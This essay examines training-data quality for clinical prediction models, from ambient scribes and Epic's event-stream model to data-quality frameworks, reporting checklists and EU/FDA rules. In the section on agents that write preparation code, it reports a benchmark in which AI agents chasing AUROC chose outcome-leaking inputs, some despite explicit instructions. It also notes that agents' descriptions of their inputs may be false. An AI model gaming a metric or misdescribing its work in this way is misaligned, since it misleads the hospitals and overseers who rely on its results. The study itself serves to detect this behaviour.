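For a model that reads notes, errors may matter less than a sudden change in style. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that notes drafted by a scribe were longer but recorded fewer symptom variables, partly because doctors did not describe their examination aloud. If Keller's ward installs a scribe in May, a model trained on earlier notes could take a missing "abdomen soft" for a different finding when the surgeon had examined the patient in silence. This is the same kind of drift as Boston's renumbered heart rates,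 except that no item number changes to reveal it. The effect probably also varies between patients. The same study found poorer summaries when patients switched between languages, and *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers.

The longer-term worry is that future models will learn from text that earlier models wrote. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a language model on 216,307 real radiology reports, had it write new ones, trained a fresh copy only on those, and repeated the cycle. By the fourth round of artificial reports, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared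 from the sample. In a related test with chest X-rays, the share of reports that gave a false all-clear rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

Some of the paper's details contradict each other. Detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30% in one passage and rises from 34% to 95% in another. More importantly, no hospital trains a model only on unchecked machine-written text. When He and colleagues mixed real reports back in, the decline slowed, and more real reports slowed it further. Adding more artificial reports did not prevent it.

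Nobody has yet measured how AI scribes affect the decision-support models that hospitals train. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that invented or omitted details could spread into risk scores, but does not measure this. Hospitals can make it possible to study the effect later by storing the scribe's draft alongside the signed note, with the product's name and version, though Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products they tested.

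## Training on whole records instead of prepared tables

For each model, developers usually choose inputs, arrange them in columns and fill in missing values. Each of these steps can make the training data differ from live records. Developers can instead train one model on the full sequence of events in millions of records and use it for many kinds of prediction. They can also give a language model a patient's chart, including the notes, and ask it a question.

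Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, call such a sequence an event stream. Each event has a time, a type (such as a lactate test) and a value. A prepared table has a cell for every measurement in every hour, and many of those cells are blank. An event stream has no blanks to fill, because a lactate test that nobody ran is not recorded as an event. Zhu and colleagues argue that using event streams avoids the bias developers introduce when they select inputs and fill gaps.

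### How a record becomes tokens

Curiosity, from the EHR company Epic, is a prominent example. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. The model reads a record as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Its vocabulary has 14,704 tokens, which stand for medical events, parts of events, ranges of values and stretches of time, rather than the words or pieces of words a language model uses.

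The table shows how Curiosity's rules would convert part of the record of Ruth Keller, the invented surgical patient.

| Entry | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Temperature and pulse, 21:40 | None |
| Antibiotic order, 23:10 | Up to three for the drug and three for its form, dose and frequency |
| Lactate sample, shortly after 23:10 | One for the test, without a value |
| Antibiotic given, 23:50 | None |
| Lactate result, 00:20 | One for the test and one for the range of the result |
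| Doctor's note, 01:30 | None |
| Sepsis code | One to three, depending on how specific the code is |

The program inserts a token for the time that passed, such as "1–5 minutes", between events that are more than a minute or so apart. The only vital signs in the vocabulary are blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index, so the fever and fast pulse that made the nurse phone the doctor are missing.

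During training, the model receives the beginning of a record and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The computer then adjusts the model to make the correct token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if *p* was 50% and 2.30 if *p* was 10%. The correct token at every step is already in the record, so nobody has to choose an outcome before training.

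### From simulated futures to a risk

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Keller will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. A program gives the model her tokens up to discharge. The model returns probabilities for the next token, and the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Each time-interval token moves a simulated clock forward. The token "1–5 minutes", for example, moves it by the interval's geometric midpoint, √(1 × 5), or about 2.2 minutes. When the clock passes 30 days, one simulated future is complete, and the program starts again from discharge.

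If 12 of 100 simulated futures contain a readmission, the estimated risk is 12%. Another 100 simulations would give a somewhat different number, and the 95% confidence interval, which reflects only this random variation, runs from about 7% to 20%. More simulations narrow the interval but do not correct errors in the model's probabilities.

Estimating the risk of a rare outcome requires many simulations. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of Epic's model, then called Comet. They ran 60 simulations per patient to predict the first appearance of diseases that fewer than 1.5% of patients developed within two years. With 60 simulations, the lowest risk above zero that the model can estimate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is higher than the average patient's risk.

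Some simulations never reach the end of the period. Each has a limit on its number of tokens, and a future full of tests and visits can use them up in a few simulated days. Waxler and colleagues calculate the risk as:

risk = *E* ÷ (*E* + *C*)

*E* is the number of simulations in which the outcome occurs within the period, and *C* is the number that reach the end of the period without it. Suppose that 12 of Keller's 100 simulations contain a readmission, 68 reach day 30 without one, and 20 stop early. The estimate is now 12 ÷ 80, or 15%, which is correct only if 3 of the 20 unfinished simulations would have led to a readmission. If none would have, the risk is 12%, and if 10 would have, it is 22%.

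In several of their tests, Nagarathnam and colleagues retry unfinished simulations and discard those that remain incomplete. They acknowledge that this mostly removes futures that cover a long time or contain many events, so the remaining ones are less representative. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), which describes another event-sequence model, uses 50 simulations per patient. If the model ends a record too early, the program discards that simulation and draws a new one. This keeps the number at 50 but can still favour certain kinds of future.

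A simulated risk also isn't enough for a doctor to decide what to do. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that models such as Foresight, ETHOS and Delphi-2M generally do not explicitly represent how a treatment would change a patient's course. Keller's readmission risk of 12% is an estimate of what happens if care continues much as it did for similar patients in the old records.

### Curiosity's results

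Epic's data come from Cosmos, a collection of de-identified records contributed by health systems that use Epic's software. Cosmos merges a patient's records from different health systems into one record. The dataset for the new Curiosity model covers 191 million patients, 49 million of them under 18, and contains 321 billion tokens. The developers trained the model on the records of 90% of these patients and kept the rest for testing.

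In 10,000 adult hospital stays, Curiosity predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the previous version and 0.719 for a supervised model trained only for this task. Its errors in predicting later laboratory values, such as cholesterol, were 18% to 46% smaller than the previous version's. Its average error for length of stay was 2.77 days, compared with 2.85 for the previous version. The two versions predicted new diseases in adults about equally well.

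The advantage over the supervised model may be partly due to a weak baseline. Waxler and colleagues gave their main supervised models only counts of each token in a patient's history, without the order or timing of events. They also tried a supervised neural network that received the full sequence, but it generally did worse than decision trees using the counts. The earlier version had a lower AUROC than the supervised models for all the diagnoses tested in patients treated for high cholesterol and for five of six new diseases, although it had higher average precision for all six.

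Curiosity can also predict deaths, which the earlier version could not. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 for deaths within 7 to 30 days of a hospital admission, 0.82 to 0.85 for deaths within 3 to 30 days of entering hospice care, and 0.92 for deaths within a year of an outpatient visit.

These figures apply to recorded deaths. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own wards but may never learn that a former patient died at home. The test data count such a patient as not having died. The one-year result is the most exposed to this error because it leaves the most time for an unrecorded death. If the missing deaths differ from the recorded ones, the model may learn to predict the deaths hospitals record rather than deaths in general. The developers fill the time after a patient's last recorded event with six-month tokens, which show only that nothing more was recorded. The patient may have died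 during that time.

All of these tests used old records, and the test patients came from the same collection of health systems and the same years as the training patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues say the model still needs prospective studies and local checks of its calibration before routine clinical use.

### Comparisons at other hospitals and on other tasks

*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) reports a test of RAVEN, an event-sequence model trained on records from NYU Langone, a health system in New York, and applied without retraining to patients at Stanford. For some conditions, RAVEN was competitive with models trained on Stanford patients. But when the local models were trained on all the available labelled examples, the best of them had a higher AUROC than RAVEN for every condition. The comparison favours the local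 models because RAVEN was not trained on any Stanford records, though a hospital choosing between the two approaches would face the same situation.

A model that needs no training for a task may still need local labels to make its predicted risks usable. *MedJev* (2026) evaluated a model that made predictions from health records without task-specific training. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.926, but the calibration error was 0.29, meaning predicted probabilities differed from actual rates by 29 percentage points on average. Developers can correct this by rescaling the predictions, but this requires data from patients with known outcomes.

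### Which preparation steps remain

Training on event streams removes the need to fill blank cells and to pick inputs separately for each prediction. The other steps are still needed, as Epic's choices show.

| Step | What Epic's developers did |
|---|---|
| Choosing patients | For the earlier version, kept adults with two face-to-face visits within two years |
| Choosing inputs | Left out notes, images, pulse and temperature, and rare tests and procedures |
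| Cleaning values | Removed implausible ones, such as a systolic blood pressure above 370 |
| Summarising | Kept only the latest vital sign of each type in a six-hour window |
| Setting times | Moved laboratory results from the time of the sample to the time of the result |
| Defining outcomes | Counted asthma as a code at two outpatient visits or one acute visit |

The earlier version applied the visit rule and excluded children, which left 118 million of more than 300 million patients. Waxler and colleagues wanted to exclude people who get most of their care elsewhere, but the rule also removes those who rarely see a doctor. Among the patients who remain, those with long records get more weight because the model learns from each token. *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026) points out that records differ greatly in length and that the usual way of assembling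 training sequences may amplify this imbalance. Sicker patients have more tests and orders, so they probably have a disproportionate influence on what the model learns.

The change in laboratory times removed a source of temporal leakage, since the earlier version placed each result at the time the sample was taken. Diagnoses still have a similar problem. Cosmos dates them only by day, so the developers place each one at midnight or at the start of the visit, whichever is later. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia at 15:00 on the third day of a stay, the training record shows the diagnosis before that morning's blood tests, although a live record at noon would not yet contain it. Waxler and colleagues did not start diagnostic predictions partway through the visit at which a patient was first diagnosed, partly because of the risk of leakage. A hospital that wanted hourly predictions during a stay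 could not avoid the risk this way.

Even converting records into tokens is a form of preparation. The earlier version of Curiosity divided each test's results into ten ranges with equal numbers of results, so a mildly raised value and a dangerous one could become the same token. The new version uses 30 ranges, with narrower ones at the extremes. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) found that encoding the parts of an event together improved predictions and required less computing. Developers make these choices once for all tasks, which saves work but means that a poor choice affects every prediction.

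A less processed record also preserves more of the hospital's practices. Curiosity learns to predict orders, visits and codes, so the futures it simulates reflect the care patients receive as well as the course of their illness. When the earlier version flagged patients weeks before a diagnosis, Waxler and colleagues could not tell whether it had recognised the disease or the tests ordered by a doctor who already suspected it. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, warns that training on raw records can build selective testing and billing-driven diagnoses into a model and pass them on to later uses. Zheng argues this without measuring it, but nothing in next-event training would remove those patterns, because reproducing them improves the model's score.

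It is also uncertain how well the models learn relationships within the body. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025), in *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*, trained two small models on data from 8,916 patients with HIV and 3,910 with dangerously low blood pressure. The simulated values looked realistic for each measurement alone, but the models often failed to reproduce the correlations between measurements. Waxler and colleagues found that their much larger model reproduced how often pairs of events occurred in the same year. The two tests differ, since a model can reproduce how often two diagnoses occur together and still get the relation between blood pressure and lactate wrong.

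The claim that less preparation narrows the gap is therefore only partly right. Less preparation removes differences that arise when the developer and the live system fill blanks in different ways, but it does not change when staff enter data, whom the records leave out or why a doctor ordered a test. None of these studies directly tested the claim by measuring whether an event-sequence model loses less performance than a table-based one when moved from stored to live records.

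### Language models reading real charts

Language models can use the notes that Curiosity leaves out, but much of the evidence for their medical ability comes from questions in which somebody has already selected the relevant facts. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public tests built from medical exams.

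*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that selection helps. It contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in the care of 976 pregnant women, based on their real records from one hospital. Each model answered every question three times, once with only the few facts needed for the answer, once with all records from the day of the decision, and once with the full record up to that point, which averaged about 31,000 tokens. The researchers removed everything recorded after the decision.

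| Model | Selected facts | Same-day records | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |

All 17 models did worse with the full record than with the selected facts, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. The questions were the same, so the drop came from trouble finding or using the relevant facts, not from a lack of medical knowledge. Accuracy fell further as records got longer, and models trained specifically on medical material had no clear advantage. Most models still did better with the full record than with the same-day records, so shortening the input is not a solution by itself. Models that first identified the information needed and then searched the record for it did best.

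The test used small or inexpensive models, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the open and medical ones. The size of the drop may therefore differ for the strongest current models.

Other studies found a similar pattern, though their comparisons were less controlled. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had to ask for information averaged over 50% accuracy on exam-style cases but under 35% on published case reports. Case reports tend to describe unusual patients, so harder diagnoses probably explain some of that difference. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients. Most models made sound decisions at the initial diagnosis, but they misjudged how far the cancer had spread and often left out necessary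 steps during follow-up.

Looking up a stated fact is much easier. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 96.4% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% for the longest quarter. A nurse who asks when Keller last had an antibiotic may get a reliable answer, but a doctor who asks whether to start one needs the model to decide which facts matter. In the same study, one Finnish-adapted model's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 6.2% when records exceeded the length it could accept, a failure that a hospital could easily overlook.

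### AI agents that write the preparation code

Language models can also prepare tables for conventional models. *FedEHR-Agents* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent at each hospital writes code to extract records, clean them, align their times and choose inputs. The agent runs the code, and if the code crashes, another component reads the error message and repairs the code. The agent then trains a prediction model and uses the results to improve its next attempt.

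Fixing crashes does not catch leakage, because code that uses a future value still runs. Using the results as feedback can make leakage more likely, since a leaked input improves the score. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an artificial dataset in which agents had to predict death in hospital. Some of the inputs, such as the length of the stay, would not be known at admission.

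When told only to maximize AUROC, agents using GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash chose leaking inputs in all ten runs each. When also told that the prediction had to be made at admission, neither did so in any of ten runs, though that result is still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 31%. In a separate test, a Claude model avoided the leak under both instructions. Among older models, DeepSeek V3 used leaking inputs in nine of ten runs despite the explicit instruction, and GPT-4o in four, though the researchers no longer have the full logs of those runs.

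A simple program that added whichever input most improved the AUROC chose the same leaks, so the problem doesn't require a language model. On 430,731 real admissions from MIMIC-IV, leaking inputs raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but average precision by 0.38. Only 2% of those patients died, so a few inputs that reveal the outcome can greatly improve precision, while the AUROC is already high and has little room to rise. A hospital that checks only the AUROC could miss the leak.

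Bao and colleagues also tested two automatic safeguards. A list of forbidden column names caught every leak until they renamed the columns, and then it caught none. A check of where each input came from and when it became available caught every leak under either set of names. But this check relies on the agent's description of an input's origin, so it can miss a leak if the description is false.

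Agents can also make mistakes that are harder to notice. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had language models prepare data from a long-running survey, which is tidier than hospital records. Data from the best model gave exactly the same results as the reference data in six simple regressions. The worst model's code ran without warnings and produced normal-looking columns, but the data contained errors that the researchers found only by comparing it with the reference cell by cell. A hospital that uses such an agent could check its output the same way, against a sample of stays that staff have prepared by hand.

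## Showing that data are fit for use, and when to collect new data

A hospital that buys a sepsis model sees the finished product and some performance figures, but not how the developer chose the label or cleaned the heart rate data. Regulators and journal reviewers are in much the same position, so all three must judge the training data mostly from documents.

*A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use. By that definition, a dataset has quality only in relation to a particular use. Ruth Keller's chart is fit for billing and for counting last year's sepsis cases, but a poor basis for a model that has to warn a doctor at 23:00. A vendor's assurance that its data are "high quality" means little unless the vendor names the use.

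### What the quality frameworks check

In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) collected 461 different terms for aspects of data quality from 120 papers. The terms often had conflicting definitions or none.

Weiskopf and Weng's framework is the simplest in common use. As Albu and colleagues summarise it, researchers check whether values are complete, correct and current. All three checks concern values already in the table. Albu and colleagues found no place in the framework for whether the cohort represents the right patients or whether the extraction left out whole inputs, so they broadened the definition of "completeness" to cover both. A table could pass all three checks and still be missing the dialysis patients whose catheters were on a separate form.

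METRIC, the framework that Schwabe and colleagues built from their 461 terms, has 15 dimensions in five groups: the measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. It covers types of patients who are missing from the data as well as informative missingness. Schwabe and colleagues also argue that cleaner data are not always better. A model trained on precise readings may fail on a ward where readings are noisy, so a developer should compare the noise in the training data with the noise expected in use.

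METRIC lists things to consider but gives no methods for measuring them or thresholds for passing. It leaves documentation and privacy to a separate category. Its "timeliness" concerns the age of the data, such as whether 20-year-old cholesterol readings can still predict heart disease. None of its 15 dimensions directly covers whether a value was visible at prediction time, a common problem in models.

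*Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (Sendak, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2022) describes a working procedure for checking data. Clinicians and data scientists first group the different names for each measurement and convert the units. They then check every input for completeness, conformance (whether values have the expected type, unit and range) and plausibility. A plausibility check might confirm that older patients die more often, or plot a blood test month by month to look for jumps. Reviewers then use the results to decide whether to keep, change or drop each input.

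The team applied this to four projects at Duke Health in North Carolina and one at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, which together covered 247,536 patients. It ran 2,999 checks. Per project, the team changed an average of 12.2 inputs and dropped 11.2, and the work involved an average of 5.8 people.

Some of the errors were large. At Jefferson, 744,761 laboratory values were strings of nines, a code for an invalid result. One Duke project found urine results mixed into its blood creatinine values, and the lung transplant team then found the same error in its own data. Another check found that two raw files covered different periods. A test set drawn from the same tables would have contained the same errors, so a good AUROC would not have ruled them out.

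Sendak and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without the procedure, so it is unknown how much it improved the models. They also did not measure how many hours it took. Their table lists 19,832 patients but only 15,634 stays for the maternity project, a mismatch that a consistency check should catch.

| Framework | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weiskopf and Weng | Whether values are present, correct and current | Patients and inputs that never reached the table |
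| METRIC | Fifteen properties, including who is represented and what gaps mean | Whether a value was visible at prediction time |
| ML-DQA | Whether each input is complete, well formed and plausible | Whether the label suits the decision |

Software can do part of this work, mostly the simpler checks. *Automating Electronic Health Record Data Quality Assessment* (Ozonze, Scott and Hopgood, 2023) reviewed 23 programs that check health records. Fifteen checked completeness, and 12 checked whether values had the right form. A pulse of 112 mistyped as 102 would pass both tests. *Assessing the practice of data quality evaluation* found a similar emphasis in PCORnet, a large American research network, whose checks focus on whether a data element is present and valid. A vendor can therefore truthfully report thousands of passed checks without having examined what the data mean.

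### What developers have to disclose

Three sets of recommendations cover what developers should document and how readers should judge it. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items to report in prediction-model studies. Authors who follow the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe how the training and test data differ in setting, patients, outcome and inputs. They also explain what users should do when input data are poor or unavailable. Keller's hospital, for example, would need a plan for a night when the laboratory feed fails.

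A paper can disclose everything and still describe a bad model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging the work itself, with 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its testing. These cover the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, reports that the questions include whether inputs are available at the time of intended use and whether there is a risk of leakage.

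In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a single answer of "no" or "probably no" put a whole area at high risk of bias, and a study needed a low risk in all four areas to be rated low overall. A huge sample therefore can't make up for an input that arrives too late. This seems right, but the reviewer can only judge what the paper reports. If it gives no times for the inputs, the right answer is "no information".

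*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which deal with who is in the data. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop them. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for dataset creators, who should document the data's origins and limitations. The other 11 are for dataset users, who should look for groups that the model might serve badly and test it on those groups.

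Compliance with the recommendations is voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires it. A developer who can't meet a recommendation is supposed to explain why and flag the gap as a possible source of harm. The recommendations don't set a list of groups because, as *Data Fit for Health Equity* explains, categories such as race and ethnicity vary too much between cultures. Users have to define the relevant ones locally. This makes the recommendations usable in any country, but it also lets a developer choose groups for which the results look good. A hospital should therefore name the groups it cares about before it sees any figures.

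### How well published studies comply

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 studies of models that predict outcomes in COVID-19 patients. All of the studies reported both developing a model and testing it on outside data, so they should have been among the more careful. Machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average, and studies using conventional statistics met 38.1% of the items in TRIPOD, the older checklist. No study fully reported a sample size calculation.

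The gap between the two groups means little, because the checklists differ and almost all the studies appeared in 2020 or 2021, before TRIPOD+AI existed. The low level in both groups is more informative, because researchers could have followed the original TRIPOD, yet only 13.2% of the studies supplied a completed checklist.

Reviews in other fields give higher figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found an average of 60% across 28 studies of cancer patients, and *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* found a median of 65% across 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because Partheniadis and colleagues counted an item only if a study reported every element. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system that should make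 comparisons easier.

The averages also don't show which items are missing. In the first of those two cancer reviews, all 28 studies described their patients and defined the outcome, but the items on usability, such as how to handle poor input data, averaged 23%. In the second, 40% of studies shared their full data and only 17% considered fairness. Authors tend to describe the model and its results well enough but say much less about how they prepared the data, which a hospital would need to know to reproduce the inputs.

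### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent body. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases and gaps, and keep track of the data's origin and preparation. Anadria and colleagues consider these requirements directly applicable to clinical decision support, but note that no one has yet proposed specific methods for meeting them.

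The Article does not set a maximum error rate, forbid the reuse of care records, or require anyone to collect new data or publish existing data. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, so a buyer should check the consolidated text for the current date.

The European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in February 2025, will require hospitals to make records available to applicants who obtain a permit from a public body. Training algorithms is one of the permitted purposes. Applicants work in a secure environment on data that doesn't include names. As adopted, most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029.

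The regulation does not require each patient's consent, but patients can opt out of secondary use without giving a reason and can change their minds later. Countries may allow exceptions to the opt-out for some public purposes. The regulation also does not require a hospital to correct its records before sharing them, so a permit does not show that the data are fit for training a model. If people who distrust the health system opt out more often, the data will include fewer of them, a model will learn less about them, and the developer will not know who is missing.

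The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies largely on nonbinding guidance. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected their training and test data and how well the data represent the intended patients. US law exempts some decision support from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves.

The public often can't find out what data support an AI device, even one the FDA has cleared. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the public summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device.

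| Missing from the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
| Number of sites | 564 | 81.6% |
| Any assessment of bias | 631 | 91.3% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 660 | 95.5% |

Three-quarters of these devices were in radiology, so the figures may not describe software that reads health records. FDA reviewers may also have seen more than the summaries contain. A bias assessment was reported for 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, up from 2.5% before. Lin and colleagues found that only six of the 691 summaries cited a randomised trial.

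Reports of harm after FDA clearance don't supply the missing information about training data. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found no reports of risks that stem from the size or representativeness of training data. The database was designed to capture device malfunctions, but a model can underestimate risk in patients unlike those in its training data without malfunctioning. FDA clearance therefore can't substitute for the data documentation and is a reason to ask for it.

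### The case for collecting data on purpose

All these standards assume that the data already exist. Anadria and colleagues question this assumption and trace it to a change in how people build models. When data were scarce, statisticians decided in advance what to measure and put much of their effort into preventing errors. As data became plentiful, developers began to take them largely at face value and to judge a model by its predictions on a test set.

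They think developers of medical AI too often look through the available records for something to predict. They compare this to cooking with whatever is in the fridge, which can turn out well but limits the menu. They want developers to start with the purpose, ask what is known about the clinical task, and then work out which facts the data must contain and how accurate those facts must be. For a model meant to detect an illness early, this means finding out which early signs exist and whether staff could record them in time.

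Anadria and colleagues argue that a developer should compare the data at hand with the data the task needs, and that a hospital has more control over how well the two match than it may think, because it runs the collection. They don't reject the reuse of care records or want to give up neural networks. Their argument is plausible, and most of the failures described in earlier sections fit it, but they did not test it on a real model or estimate what purposeful collection would cost.

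To build a dataset for Keller's ward, nurses might measure lactate in every participating patient at fixed times, whether or not anybody was worried, and record any concern when it arose. A missing test would then no longer suggest that a doctor had considered the patient well. Reviewers would later decide who had developed sepsis and when it began. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, the study would need 4,000 participants to include 200 cases. Testing each participant three times a day for three days would require 36,000 lactate tests, and reviewing each patient for 20 minutes would take more than 1,300 hours. If the hospital treats 12,000 surgical patients a year and a third agree to take part, recruitment would last a year.

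In 2022 the US National Institutes of Health launched Bridge2AI, a programme to create datasets designed for AI, with a planned budget of $130 million over four years. One of its projects, AI-READI, set out to examine 4,000 people with and without type 2 diabetes, balanced by sex, race and severity of the disease. The budget also covers several other projects, training and shared tools, so it can't be used to work out a cost per participant. But its size shows why a hospital could not collect data this way for each of the dozens of models it might want.

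### What purposeful collection cannot fix

Daly (2026), in *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, sees the shortage as one of access to large, detailed datasets. Many health systems can't share records across institutions, and a single hospital may have only a handful of patients with a rare disease. Epic's Cosmos is larger than any purpose-built study will be. Daly discusses ways to use sensitive records without pooling them, such as federated networks, in which each hospital trains models on its own data.

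I would not treat these as rival answers to one question.

More records help when a dataset has too few patients, but not when the needed facts were never recorded. For example, Cosmos has millions of records, but depression that no doctor noticed is still missing from them.

Collecting new data also introduces selection bias, because people have to volunteer. About 5.5% of the roughly 9.2 million people invited to join UK Biobank, a British research study, took part. Fry and colleagues reported in 2017 that, at ages 70 to 74, death rates were 46% lower among male participants and 56% lower among female participants than in the general population. A model that learned absolute risks from such volunteers would underestimate the risks for ordinary patients. On Keller's ward, the frailest patients might well be the most likely to decline nine extra blood tests.

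Newly collected data may also be out of date by the time a study has recruited, followed up and reviewed its patients, for example because the laboratory has changed its analyser. Care records keep arriving, so a developer can use them to update a model without starting a new study.

### Adding a little to routine care

A hospital can also keep using its existing records and add the few facts that a model most needs. Anadria and colleagues suggest labelling records with the patient's clinical pathway and filling gaps in data on outcomes and social circumstances. In some projects that Sendak and colleagues describe, clinical leaders saw how incomplete the data were and pushed for workflow changes to capture more.

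A hospital could add a field to its lactate test orders in which doctors select "routine", "suspected infection" or "other" as the reason for the test. Developers could then separate tests that reflect suspicion from those that don't. If the field takes four seconds to fill in and the hospital orders 300 tests a day, its doctors would spend a total of 20 minutes a day on it. A field in which nurses rate their concern about a patient each time they record vital signs would take longer. At five seconds per rating, six times a day for 400 patients, nurses would spend a total of three hours and 20 minutes a day on it.

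The people who spend those seconds get nothing back from the developer, and if the field is compulsory, they may just click the first option. Ozonze and colleagues list remedies from earlier studies, including training, incentives and screens that follow the order in which staff work. Albu and colleagues observe that staff generally record data more carefully when the hospital also needs the data for national quality reports. Staff are more likely to keep filling in a new field if somebody on the ward uses the entries, for instance if the night doctor sees a list of the nurses' concern ratings. The hospital should also check a sample of entries by asking the people who made them.

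Sampling can reduce the burden of collecting new data. Measuring lactate in a random 5% of 12,000 surgical patients takes 600 extra tests a year and would show how often patients who would otherwise go untested have high lactate. Phoning 500 discharged patients for ten minutes each takes 83 hours and would find complications treated elsewhere. To find overlooked depression, giving 1,000 patients a short questionnaire would be more useful than adding another million charts.

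Reusing medical records is reasonable if they contain the necessary facts by the time the prediction is made and the developer can measure the remaining errors. If the outcome is missing, or is recorded only for patients whom doctors already suspected of having the condition, someone has to collect it, at least for a sample of patients.

### Questions to put to a developer

A hospital can send these questions before it sees a demonstration. An answer in the right-hand column is a reason to stop and investigate, though not always to reject the model.

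| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which decision will the output change, and who makes it? | "It helps clinicians manage sepsis." |
| What exactly is the label, and who or what assigned it? | A billing code, or "sepsis" without a definition |
| Which patients did each rule exclude, and will the live system exclude them too? | No patient flow chart, or a rule based on length of stay |
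| When does each input become visible to staff? | Event dates only, with no statement of variable availability |
| What does the model receive when a test is missing, in training and in live use? | "The software takes care of that." |
| Which inputs did you change or drop after checking them with clinicians? | "None." |
| How well does the model perform before the first related order or treatment? | A single AUROC for the whole stay |
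| How many alerts will our staff answer for each correct one? | A PPV from a balanced dataset |
| Which groups did you test separately, and who is absent from the data? | "Race is not an input, so the model can't be biased." |
| What happened in a silent trial at a hospital like ours? | Results from old records only |
| Which change in our practice would make the model wrong, and who would notice? | "It retrains automatically." |
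| Which fact would you have collected if you could? | "Nothing. We have millions of records." |
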